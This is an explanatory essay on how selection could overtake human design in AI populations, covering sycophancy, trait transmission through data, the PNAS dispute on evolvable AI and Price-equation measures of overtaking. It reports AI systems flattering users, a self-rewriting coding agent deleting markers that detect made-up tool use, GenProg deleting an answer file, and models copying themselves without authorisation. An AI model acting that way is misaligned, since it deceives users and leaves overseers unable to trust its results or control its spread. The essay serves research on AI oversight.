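# When selection could overtake human design in AI populations

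## Background on how AI traits spread and what selection means

Traits are features that can differ between AI systems and that later systems can inherit, such as a tendency to flatter users or frequent use of a particular phrase. Today's AI systems have the traits they do mostly because developers put them there. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google decide which systems to train, release and withdraw.

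A trait can also become common because versions of a system that have it leave more copies or descendants than versions that lack it. Biologists call this selection, and in nature it happens without anyone deciding anything. Both causes are at work in AI. Human control depends on how much of the change comes from each, and on what could shift the balance towards selection.

### Models, copies and agents

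An AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, which determine what the model produces for a given input. A developer gets these weights by training the model. Computers repeatedly feed it examples from a vast number of them, score its output, and adjust the weights to improve the score. The weights usually stay fixed after training, and anyone who has the file can copy it.

A running copy is that file loaded onto chips and answering requests. A popular model runs as many copies at once, all with the same weights. An agent is a running copy plus software that lets it take actions, such as opening web pages, running programs, and working through a long task without a person approving each step. Two agents with identical weights can still behave quite differently if they are given different instructions. Most products place a system prompt, a block of standing text from the developer,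 ahead of whatever the user types.

Weights, code, instructions and training data can all pass from one AI system to another. Systems linked by this descent form a lineage, and a version that differs from others in at least one trait is a variant. Descent through training data is the least obvious kind, and its main example is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

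### How a developer chooses

After a ChatGPT update went wrong, OpenAI described how it trains such updates in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Staff start with a base model that has already learned to continue text and train it further on ideal answers written by humans or existing models. During reinforcement learning, the model then writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (OpenAI's written statement of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. How much each signal counts affects how the model behaves after training.

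At OpenAI, a finished candidate goes through automated tests, safety checks that can block a launch, and hands-on sessions with experts, which the company calls "vibe checks". If it looks good, a small number of users get it in an A/B test, and staff compare their ratings and usage with those of users on the old version. People then decide whether to launch it. A launch makes the candidate the version everybody gets, which is about as strong a promotion as a variant can receive. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. The company can also withdraw a version from everybody. When it pulled an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, the full rollback took about 24 hours.

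At every one of these points a person could have chosen otherwise. That is the sense in which developers control AI traits today.

### The conditions for selection

The standard conditions for evolution by natural selection are variation, heredity and unequal reproduction. The biologist Richard Lewontin distilled them from Darwin's argument in *The Units of Selection* (1970) and reworded them in 1978. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* compares the two versions. The later one is easier to apply to AI because it requires traits, rather than fitness, to be heritable.

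Variation means that individuals differ. For example, the versions of GPT-4o in ChatGPT in mid-April 2025 and on April 25 differed in how much they flattered users.

Heredity means that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) report a case of this in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They prompted a "teacher" model to prefer owls, had it write nothing but sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on the numbers. This raised the rate at which the student named the owl as its favourite animal from 12% to more than 60%. In another experiment, the teacher had picked up broadly harmful behaviour from training on insecure code. Its student, which again saw only filtered numbers, gave harmful answers to neutral questions in about 10% of cases, roughly ten times the rate of the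 controls. Traits did not pass on when teacher and student started from different base models, unless those models were closely matched.

Unequal reproduction means that some variants leave more offspring than others. In the last days of April 2025, for example, OpenAI moved all of ChatGPT's GPT-4o users from a flattering version of the model back to its predecessor.

A variant's fitness is the number of copies or descendants it leaves relative to others. A fit variant isn't necessarily a good one. For example, a poor model that ten million people insist on keeping is fitter than an excellent one that nobody runs.

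Evolution by selection also requires that the parents with many offspring be the ones whose offspring resemble them, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to the philosopher Samir Okasha. If a flattering model wins most of the users, but its developer builds the next model from a different parent and different data, flattery spreads for a while as the model is copied, but the next model does not inherit it.

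Lewontin stressed how little the principles assume. They specify no mechanism of inheritance, so they cover cultural transmission as well as genes. They don't require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria with plenty of food still undergo selection if one divides faster. Nor do they require a wish to reproduce, which RNA molecules lack. His review includes experiments on bare RNA mixed with a copying enzyme and the necessary ingredients. Copying errors produced mutants, one of which resisted a chemical that slows RNA copying. With the chemical present, ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0. If the two started in equal numbers with enough ingredients, the mutant would lead by about 40,000 to one after an hour. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage. Fitness therefore always depends on the surroundings as well as the variant.

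*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes a digital counterpart, a small language model that copies itself and passes variations on to its copies, which gives it both heredity and variation. Its "genome" is program code written by a much larger model. The original copied itself too well for the researchers to see whether selection could improve it, so they built a deliberately clumsy copier and let it evolve in a population. The network copies itself by outputting text byte by byte, and here too a desire for offspring plays no part.

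One more distinction prevents a lot of confusion. A single model changes during its training run, and *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats that as development, the equivalent of an animal growing up. Selection happens among whole trained models, as people copy some, distil some into successors and abandon others. The pure case appears in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), a mathematical study in which two lineages keep fixed behaviours and only their shares of the population change. With made-up numbers: one model flatters in 10% of its answers, another in 30%, and each has half the users. The average is 20%. If four-fifths of users drift to the second model, the average rises to 26%, although neither model has changed at all. (The Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, separates this kind of change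 from change in what offspring inherit.)

Dan Hendrycks brought the argument into AI safety with "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023). He argued that AI populations are likely to meet all three conditions, and that competition among companies and militaries would then favour agents that deceive people and gain power, whether or not any developer intended it.

### Flattery by design, by breeding and in the open

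Researchers call flattery in AI systems sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophancy only when the model should have corrected or resisted the user. The trait is widespread. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. The models also sided with the writer, on average, in 51% of posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

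The simplest way for such a trait to become more or less common is design, in which a developer changes it on purpose. After the April 2025 rollback, OpenAI refined its training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. Design can also strengthen a trait. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) prompted a chatbot to flatter more. Before the change, it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration that favoured the user's initial leaning than one that went against it. The new prompt widened that gap to 59 points.

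In breeding, humans decide which variants reproduce, as pigeon fanciers do. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, call this the breeder scenario, in a paper that belongs to an exchange in the journal PNAS over whether such breeding keeps AI evolution under control. The April 2025 update is a good example of breeding with an unwanted result. OpenAI had several candidate improvements, each of which looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the combined model. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but no deployment test tracked sycophancy, and the company launched. Its own Model Spec discourages sycophancy. Staff chose for user approval, and flattery came along with it. (Breeders of flat-faced dogs did not set out to produce laboured breathing either.)

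In an open environment, selection acts on AI systems and nobody can veto the result. Müller and colleagues call this the ecosystem scenario. *The evolution of AI* (2026), a plain-language account in Open Forum, describes variants that compete, recombine and spread with little oversight. For example, two hobbyists might each publish a fork, or modified copy, of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. One fork flatters users more than the other. People enjoy it, download it and recommend it, and other hobbyists build their own forks on top of it. Flattery becomes more common across the whole population, and no company can order a rollback because the copies are on thousands of other people's machines.

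The evidence on whether users prefer flattering AI appears contradictory at first. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated flattering answers about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use the AI again. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that people considered their extra-flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, with weaker evidence that they were less keen to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared 54 other models and saw no clear rise in sycophancy over time.

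I think the difference lies mostly in what each team compared.

Cheng and colleagues compared an AI that flattered users about as much as commercial models do with one that didn't flatter them, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary flattery with heavy flattery. Users seem to like some flattery but tire of too much. Selection by users would then make blunt models more flattering and grovelling models less so. But all of these experiments measured people's preferences over a short period, and none of the models left descendants.

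### Who else influences which traits spread

Users influence which traits are selected through their ratings, through A/B tests, and by starting or stopping use of a model. They also change the behaviour of the copy they are talking to. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. The popular theory that human raters teach models to flatter had weaker support. In three large collections of human judgements, the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

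Customers also affect which traits spread. A business that builds a product on a model chooses which model to pay for and writes the model's instructions, and a developer that loses such customers has a reason to change what it sells. People who make forks of a model change its weights directly.

AI systems also write some of the example answers used in training and grade others. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against an AI judge whose scoring criteria stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy. That model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than a model whose judge downplayed those values. The team had picked values likely to have this effect, and when values were chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The result therefore shows that a judge's criteria can make a model more agreeable in this way,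 but it is little evidence of how often they do.

### How a trait spreads that no developer wanted

The best-documented case is in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which describes how the company's models began to put goblins, gremlins and similar creatures into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Investigators traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. A reward signal meant to encourage playful, nerdy language had scored answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

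That explains the goblins in answers with the Nerdy prompt, but the tic also grew at nearly the same relative rate in answers without it. OpenAI describes a loop in which training rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contain the tic, the model produces the tic more often, and developers reuse its answers as training data. The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. Staff then added a written instruction to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to reduce the mentions of goblins.

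The tic spread without anyone intending it. It came with something else that developers rewarded, passed into later training through reused data, and went unnoticed for months because it was harmless in any single answer. The tic is trivial, but the experiments with owls and insecure code suggest that more serious traits can spread in similar ways, including through data that looks clean.

In both OpenAI cases people noticed and stepped in, within days for the flattery and over several months for the goblins. Overtaking is the point at which selection that developers did not set changes a trait faster than they can correct it. Six developments could bring that point closer:

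- AI systems that do AI research take over some of the choices about data, rewards and candidate models that people used to make.
- Agents that start other agents, or help to train their own successors, can pass traits on without a developer looking at each step.
- An agent that earns money and buys its own computing could keep running after its developer stopped paying for it.
- Open-weight models let anyone copy, modify and merge them, and their developers cannot recall the files.
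- Systems that keep learning after release can acquire traits that no test before the launch could have caught.
- Users who are attached to a model sometimes fight its retirement, and if they succeed its traits stay in circulation longer than the developer planned.

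## The dispute over whether human breeding keeps AI evolution under control

Researchers disagree about how close these six developments bring AI to evolving without human control. The main exchange ran in the journal PNAS in 2026. In April, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in "Evolvable AI" that AI might soon undergo full Darwinian evolution. The philosopher Maarten Boudry answered in July with a letter, "Domesticated, not feral", and the three replied. All four think that AI evolving in the wild would be dangerous, but they disagree about how near it is and how well human breeding guards against it.

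### What would make AI evolvable

The abstract of *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, posted by The Living Library, calls AI evolvable if its components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. Technically, this requires changes to last from one copy to the next. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, in The Brighter Side of News, lists several carriers of such changes: inherited weights, merges of models, and adapters, which are small add-on files that alter a model's behaviour. Ecologically, systems must compete in a setting where no developer sets the criteria for success. Variants that spread fast, take resources or evade restrictions then leave the most copies.

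Müller and colleagues accept that AI has not met all of these conditions. Humans still maintain the systems, and deployment policy limits open-ended evolution. In April they also wrote that known agents could not fully replicate themselves. By July, *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cited one experiment in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting and another in which models exploited security holes to copy themselves without authorisation. They said that evolution had not produced these abilities, but that the abilities open the way to the ecosystem scenario. They also argued that the danger does not depend on human-level intelligence, since the rabies virus has no brain and still changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread.

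Most current uses of evolution in AI belong to the breeder scenario. Promptbreeder, for example, varies the instructions given to a language model and keeps the ones that work best. The Darwin Gödel Machine is contested. It uses a language model to rewrite a coding agent, and the versions that do well on tests are used to produce further versions. Müller and colleagues see techniques like this as "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Boudry's essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which he condensed into his PNAS letter, objects that humans chose the coding tests and so still decide which agents reproduce.

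He is right that people chose the tests, but they could still breed something they didn't want. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* reports that one descendant in that project earned a perfect score by removing the markers researchers relied on to detect made-up tool use.

### Parasites in digital ecosystems

The paper's evidence about ecosystems comes largely from Tierra, which Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago. Self-copying programs competed for memory and processor time, and Ray set no goal for them. Parasites evolved that skipped the resource-intensive copying steps and used a neighbour's code instead. Hosts then evolved resistance, other programs began to exploit the parasites, and cheats invaded groups of cooperators. Another platform, Avida, gave each program its own protected memory and rewarded programs for performing logic tasks. Contests between hosts and parasites in Avida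 repeatedly produced more complex functions.

A later digital study, *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, shows how easily parasites arise. A mutation deletes part of a replicator's program, leaving a mutant that can no longer copy itself but resembles its parent closely enough that it may get past other replicators' defences. New parasites kept arising this way throughout the run.

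Müller and colleagues conclude that selfish behaviour is the default wherever multiplication, heredity, variation and selection combine in an ecosystem. The experiments support that fairly well, but they are much weaker evidence that AI will end up in such an ecosystem. Researchers typically start Tierra and Avida with hand-written programs that can already copy themselves, as *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* notes, and that ability is in dispute for AI.

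### Why inherited improvements could speed things up

AI systems can inherit what their predecessors learned, because the improvement can go straight into the weights or code that the next version receives. Biologists call this Lamarckian inheritance, as if a blacksmith's children were born with the strong arms he developed at work. An AI system might also work out what function it lacks and find code that supplies it. Open Forum compares this to bacteria picking up resistance genes from unrelated lineages.

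*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* quantifies how much faster a population adapts when its members learn and pass on what they learn. In its example, the environment changes and only one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the best way for the new conditions. The rest grow more slowly. Under selection alone, the population needs about 145 generations to eliminate 99% of the lost growth. If the badly adapted lineage closes a tenth of its remaining gap each generation by learning, and passes the result on, the population needs 22 generations. If that lineage also tries one random improvement per generation, the population needs 6.2.

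Those figures assume that learning works well. When learning closes only 1% of the gap per generation, the same model needs 223 generations, which is slower than selection alone. Weak learners improve just enough to keep competing with the well-adapted lineage, which delays its takeover.

### The argument from domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2024) respond to Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection would favour selfish AI. They think he uses "natural selection" in two different senses. Pedigree dogs and wolves both meet Lewontin's conditions, but the prediction of selfish, dominance-seeking creatures holds only for blind selection, where nobody is choosing.

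Boudry and Friederich ask who controls AI reproduction. People decided which GPT models to build, release and drop; GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild. Dog breeders who wanted meek animals killed the aggressive ones or kept them from mating, and developers have similar reasons to weed out AI that deceives people or grabs power. AI that is domesticated in this sense can still be dangerous. An army could breed lethal AI while fully controlling its reproduction, just as some people bred dogs to fight.

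They argue that competition between companies need not undermine this, since aviation and nuclear power became safer in competitive markets where customers, regulators and liability laws punished accidents. They admit that AI has far more uses, and so more ways to fail, and that engineers understand it less well than they understand a reactor.

Müller and colleagues reply that breeders of cattle and crops selected traits such as milk yield, which don't help an organism escape, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, the advantage that lets humans stay in charge. Boudry answers that chess computers play far better than grandmasters and are no harder to control. By the standards of Boudry's own paper with Friederich, this is a poor test, because the worry is about systems that have a conception of what they are and how they affect the world, which chess programs lack.

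Boudry's answer is better on open-weight models, where Müller and colleagues say that AI development looks more like ecology than breeding because many users and hobbyists do the choosing. Boudry points out that thousands of farmers and dog owners, each with their own preferences, produced crop varieties and dog breeds without a central programme. Varied tastes should also make it less likely that all AI converges on one selfish type.

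That shows that the selection isn't blind, but it doesn't show that anyone controls the outcome. When hobbyists spread a fork that flatters users, each of them chooses to share it, but none of them chooses the combined effect. Boudry and Friederich suggest that a self-improving AI would plan its own evolution, but that wouldn't show human control either, because the foresight would be the AI's.

Müller and colleagues warn that deception stops selectors from telling which systems are safe. Boudry thinks that models which appear to deceive are mostly continuing the kind of story they were given, and that labs retrain them when this happens, so deception lowers fitness. In a later response, *What Does AI Want?*, he adds that a language model's propagation doesn't depend at all on how well it deceives. That is hard to accept, because OpenAI launched a flattering ChatGPT update partly because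 users in a trial liked it. A variant that looks better than it is can leave more copies, and retraining only works against deception that somebody has noticed.

The two sides come closest to agreeing on testing. Müller and colleagues say that evaluators of complex AI will have to judge it by its behaviour, as a breeder judges a bull, and will miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry calls this "probably true, and not without risk", and notes that breeders have always worked this way. Some breeders produced poisonous potatoes. *The artificial life lesson* describes several similar failures in GenProg, a tool that evolves repairs for faulty programs. One test checked whether a program's output was sorted, so GenProg produced a program that returned an empty list. In another case, it produced a program that deleted the file of correct answers, after which every program got full marks.

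### What Boudry concedes about uncontrolled evolution

Boudry's reassurance holds only if humans keep control of AI reproduction. He and Friederich accept that superintelligent AIs could pose a grave danger to human societies if they reproduced and competed without supervision. In his essay, Boudry also calls it plausible that self-replicating AI is "bound to happen at some point", through an accident or malice. He grants that such systems would probably be very hard to eradicate, since each attempt would favour the variants best at evading it. He thinks self-replicating agents in the wild should likely be banned outright, and he endorses the proposal to ban their release.

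He does not concede that current techniques bring this close or that it would end the world. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has run for decades without a true catastrophe. But Boudry and Friederich's paper lists most computer viruses as marginal cases of selection because they have no source of variation. Their history is therefore weak evidence about what would happen with programs that evolve.

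Boudry also says that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But parasites need their hosts, so the comparison is reassuring only as long as AI needs people. Müller and colleagues prefer the example of cyanobacteria, which made much of the planet hostile to earlier forms of life through photosynthesis, without intending to harm them.

### What precaution justifies when the odds are disputed

Müller and colleagues rely on the precautionary principle in their reply. As the 1992 Rio Declaration words it, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Müller and colleagues then adopt a stronger rule, saying that the only acceptable course is to act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, because the possible outcomes include the collapse of human society. They also appeal to the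 "intuition" they share with Hendrycks, although the reply's title says the threat is too grave to leave to intuition.

The two rules can lead to different decisions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that collapse would cost a million units, and that one expert puts its probability at 10% and another at 0.01%. A measure that halved the risk would be worth 50,000 units on the first estimate and 50 on the second. A ban on releasing self-replicating agents might cost 20 units, so it would pass on both estimates. An end to all open-weight releases might cost 5,000, so it would pass only on the first. The Rio rule supports the ban whichever expert is right, but it doesn't support the more expensive measure until the range of probability estimates has been narrowed.

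The researchers' main recommendation goes well beyond the easy measure. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, reports it as centralised human control over AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete". Without better evidence, only the worst-case rule supports this, and that rule fails when every option has a terrible worst case. Boudry expects that people will need docile AI to hunt down feral AI. If so, holding back AI is also dangerous.

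Boudry objects that advocates of precaution weigh the harms of a new technology but overlook the harms of doing without it. He cites the suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, even though COVID itself caused far more clots. Yet he takes seriously the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's exception for risks that are truly catastrophic and irreversible. Releasing an AI model is a reasonable candidate for this exception, since a government cannot recall the files afterwards the way it can lift a ban.

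### How far the animal comparison holds

A sheepdog is tame partly because people choose its mates and partly because it inherited a temperament that can persist without a breeder. A reader of Boudry's essay remarked that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them. Domestication can leave animals poorly equipped for life in the wild, but the review *Getting Back to Nature* describes domesticated animals and plants returning to the wild and their genes spreading there. Most house cats already choose their own mates without going wild.

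Biologists disagree about whether human control defines domestication. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) argue in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* that domestic species arose from a wider range of interactions than a definition based on human control allows. It still makes sense to check whether humans control reproduction in AI, but biology does not guarantee that such control brings tameness.

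The reassuring part of the comparison with dog breeding fails for software in two ways. Owners can't rewrite the genes behind a dog's temperament, but a chatbot's good behavior comes largely from the later stages of training, and anyone with the weights can train the model further. A runaway dog also needs a mate and months to produce a litter, while one copied file can become thousands of running systems as soon as someone supplies the chips.

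The paper also overstates its side of the contrast. It says that animal breeders selected for traits unrelated to control, but dog breeders selected for obedience. AI developers select for both obedience and intelligence, and nobody yet knows which will matter more.

The alarming half also has weak points. An escaped model needs chips, electricity and usually somebody's money, whereas a feral pig finds its own food. The pig also has wild ancestors. Müller and colleagues had asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment", and Boudry objected that the COVID virus came from a lineage that had undergone hundreds of millions of years of selection in the wild. They replied that they were referring to the routes by which new diseases reach humans, which were known beforehand and which stricter regulation could have constrained. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes. His point about ancestry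 stands, but a model's lack of wild ancestors is less of a safeguard than an animal's would be, because a model can borrow code that humans have already written.

The comparison with antibiotic resistance is looser than the paper suggests. An antibiotic acts on a huge population of bacteria that differ from one another, whereas deleting nine of ten identical copies of a model selects for nothing. Imperfect control leads to resistance only if the survivors differ from those removed in ways they can pass on, and if they keep reproducing.

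### Facts that would settle the dispute

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, complain that regulators can't use the distinction between breeding and ecosystems until somebody makes it measurable. Much of the dispute does come down to facts that researchers could check:

- Müller and colleagues think AI is close to reproducing in the wild, and Boudry thinks current techniques do not lead there. Trials in a sealed network, with no human help, would show how many generations a lineage survives and whether its changes carry over.
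- Boudry expects selfish drives to need thousands or even millions of generations of blind selection, while the authors expect inherited improvements to shorten the process. Researchers could let sandboxed agents pass on what they learn, and count the generations until the agents begin to resist deletion.
- They disagree about whether greater intelligence erodes control. Giving successive models the same oversight tests would help, provided the models understand their own situation, which rules out chess programs.
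- Boudry believes that deception costs a model descendants, and the authors believe it can survive selection. A lab could plant a known hidden behaviour in several candidate models, put them through its normal release process, and count how many get through.
- For open-weight models, the question is whether many separate choosers pull traits in different directions or in the same one. Family trees of forks, with the same traits measured at every branch, would answer it.
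- Boudry expects defenders to keep pace with feral AI. Exercises that pit docile systems against self-copying ones that can change would be a fairer test than the history of computer viruses.

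## A measure of when selection outpaces design

Finding out whether developers still control a trait requires separating the change caused by selection from the change caused by everything else. Evolutionary biologists have had a formula for this since the early 1970s. George Price first derived it for genes, then extended it to any group whose members can be matched as parents and offspring, which includes AI systems.

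### The Price equation

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it like this:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

- z is the value of the trait in one parent. For a trait that a system either has or lacks, z is 1 or 0. For flattery it could be the share of answers that flatter.
- z̄ is the average of z across the population, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from parents to offspring.
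- w is a parent's relative fitness, meaning the number of descendants it leaves divided by the average number. A parent with w = 1 does exactly as well as average.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait: the average of w times z, minus the average of w times the average of z. It is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more descendants.
- Δz is the difference between a parent's trait and the average trait of its own descendants.
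- E means the average over all parents, so E(w Δz) is the average change between parent and offspring, with more weight on parents that leave more descendants.

The covariance is the selection term. The rest is the transmission term, which covers every way descendants differ from their parents. For AI, that includes retraining, filtering the training data and editing a system prompt.

The equation always balances, because it only rearranges definitions. Some critics therefore find it empty, and compare it to the footballer's remark that a team wins by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that. He values the equation as a definition of selection and doesn't think it predicts anything by itself. A definition is enough here, because anyone with two surveys of a population and a record of who descends from whom can use it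 to calculate how much of the change was due to selection.

### A worked example

Suppose 100 copies of various models are running, and 20 of them carry some trait. Over one round of copying, each carrier leaves 1.5 times as many descendants as a non-carrier.

That makes 30 descendants of carriers and 80 of non-carriers, a total of 110, or 1.1 per parent. A carrier's relative fitness is 1.5 divided by 1.1, or 1.364. The average of w times z is 0.2 × 1.364 = 0.273, and subtracting the average trait value of 0.2 leaves a covariance of 0.073. If every descendant matches its parent, the transmission term is zero and selection raises the trait's share from 20% to 27.3%.

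Now suppose the developer retrains some of the descendants, and this removes the trait from 3 of the 30 that would have carried it, or 10%. The trait's share still rises, to 27 of 110, or 24.5%. To hold the share at 20%, or 22 of 110, retraining would have to remove the trait from 8 of the 30, or 26.7%.

If the developer keeps removing the trait from 10% of carriers' descendants every round, and nothing else changes, the trait's share climbs to 70% and stays there. By then most of a carrier's competitors are carriers too, so selection adds only as many carriers as retraining removes. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (Frank, 2011) describes this kind of balance between improvement by selection and decay in transmission. To eliminate the trait from any starting share, the developer would have to remove it from at least a third of carriers'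 descendants every round.

### Splitting fitness and defining overtaking

So far the example leaves out who gave carriers their advantage. Fitness can be split into two parts, w = D + O. D counts the descendants that developers create when they launch a model, deploy more copies of it or choose it as the parent of the next one. O counts the descendants that anyone or anything else creates, including users, hobbyists who make forks, and agents that start other agents. (Both are divided by the same population average as before.) Covariances add up, so the equation becomes:

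Δz̄ = Cov(D, z) + Cov(O, z) + E(w Δz)

The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 spread through D, because OpenAI launched it. A flattering fork that hobbyists pass around spreads through O.

In the example of 100 copies, suppose developers' choices produce 0.7 of each carrier's 1.5 descendants and other people's choices produce 0.8. For each non-carrier's single descendant, the figures are 0.9 and 0.1. Developers are already selecting against the trait. The carriers' share would stay level if 22 of the 110 descendants were carriers. Developers' choices lower that number by 3.2, but other people's choices raise it by 11.2, which gives 30 carriers. Retraining at the 10% rate removes 3 of them, leaving 27, as before.

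Selection has overtaken design when, over a given period, the selection that developers did not set, Cov(O, z), changes the trait's average by more than developers could change it in the opposite direction. Developers can counter this selection by choosing different variants and by retraining. This working definition uses terms from Price's equation, which does not itself include a threshold for losing control.

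In the example, selection by others adds 11.2 carriers and developers remove 6.2. Selection has overtaken the developers if 10% is the most that retraining can achieve, but not if they could have reached 40% and didn't try, even though the trait spreads equally fast in both cases. A rising share is therefore not enough to show overtaking. But developers can't correct a trait they haven't noticed, so their real capacity is close to zero until they detect it.

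The definition also leaves out some changes that developers don't control. If a hobbyist retrains a fork to flatter more, the effect falls in the transmission term because the hobbyist is changing descendants. The same is true when an AI designs its successor. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this case, with humans setting fitness but having no say over what the successors are like. Developers have to offset these changes too, so it makes sense to split the transmission term by who made each change.

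Assigning each descendant to D or O is often harder than in the example. When a developer offers a model and a business chooses it, both help produce the new copy. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) shows how to divide fitness among several causes with regression, a statistical method that estimates how much fitness changes with each cause while the others stay fixed. If the regression leaves out a cause that matters, that cause's effect can be credited to the wrong party.

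Regression also helps when traits are correlated. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), a market rewarded language models for using few tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. Token use fell, as intended, but accuracy also collapsed, although the market did not reward inaccuracy. The covariance between accuracy and fitness would be negative in such a market only because accurate models used more tokens. A developer who saw only that covariance might mistakenly look for a preference for wrong answers.

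### Why speed matters

A selective advantage acts once per copying cycle, so how fast a trait spreads in calendar time depends on how long a cycle lasts. The spread is easiest to calculate using odds, the number of carriers of the trait divided by the number of non-carriers. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) shows that a constant advantage multiplies these odds by the same factor every cycle, provided that descendants inherit the trait faithfully.

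A trait with a 1.2-fold advantage per cycle that starts in 1% of the population takes about 25 cycles to reach half of it, because its odds start at 1 to 99 and have to grow 99-fold. If models are replaced once a year, developers have about 25 years to respond. If agents copy and modify themselves every week, developers have about half a year.

The trait takes about 13 cycles to reach 10% of the population, which is more than half of that time. If cycles are weekly and a developer who notices the trait at 10% takes 13 weeks to test and release a fix, the trait will have spread to 54% of the population by then.

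The same arithmetic applies to regular corrections. If cycles are weekly, a developer who retrains every four weeks has to remove a rare trait from about 52% of carriers each time just to keep it from growing. If cycles are yearly, the developer has to remove it from only about 1.4% each time, even though the trait's advantage per cycle is the same. A measure of overtaking therefore has to compare selection and correction over the same period of calendar time.

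Safety tests can go out of date for the same reason. In one of Cadotte's examples, a cautious variant has a 1% chance of producing an unauthorised copy at each opportunity, and a reckless one has a 51% chance. The reckless variant starts as 10% of the population and reproduces twice as fast. The population's average risk starts at 6%, below a limit of 11%, but rises to 10.1% after one generation and 16.4% after two. Neither variant has changed its behaviour, so testing each of them again would give the same results.

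*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models what happens after humans stop controlling which AI systems reproduce. The mix of AI types does not change immediately, even if the new conditions no longer favour the alignment that human control had produced. Good behaviour in the first months would therefore be weak evidence that it will last. The length of this lag depends on how strong selection is and how many AI generations pass in one human generation.

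### Counting copies instead of shares

For copies that nobody authorised, the number carrying a trait matters most, and the trait's share of the population can hide it. If the share falls from 20% to 10% while the population grows fourfold, the number of carriers doubles. Removing every variant at the same rate cuts the numbers but leaves the shares unchanged.

The number of copies grows when copies are added faster than they are removed. Suppose that unauthorised copies double every 3 days when nobody removes them. Their continuous growth rate is ln 2 / 3, or about 23% a day, which compounds to 26% over a full day because new copies start copying within the day. At that rate, a copy produces one new copy every 4.3 days on average. To shrink the population, removal therefore has to cut the mean lifetime of a copy below 4.3 days, so that the average copy is gone before it has replaced itself.

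Near that threshold, a small change in how quickly defenders delete copies can determine whether the population grows or shrinks. If they take 5 days on average to find and delete a copy, the population doubles about every 22 days, but if they take 4 days, it halves about every 37 days. These figures assume that every copy faces the same risk of deletion at every moment, which is false if some variants hide better than others.

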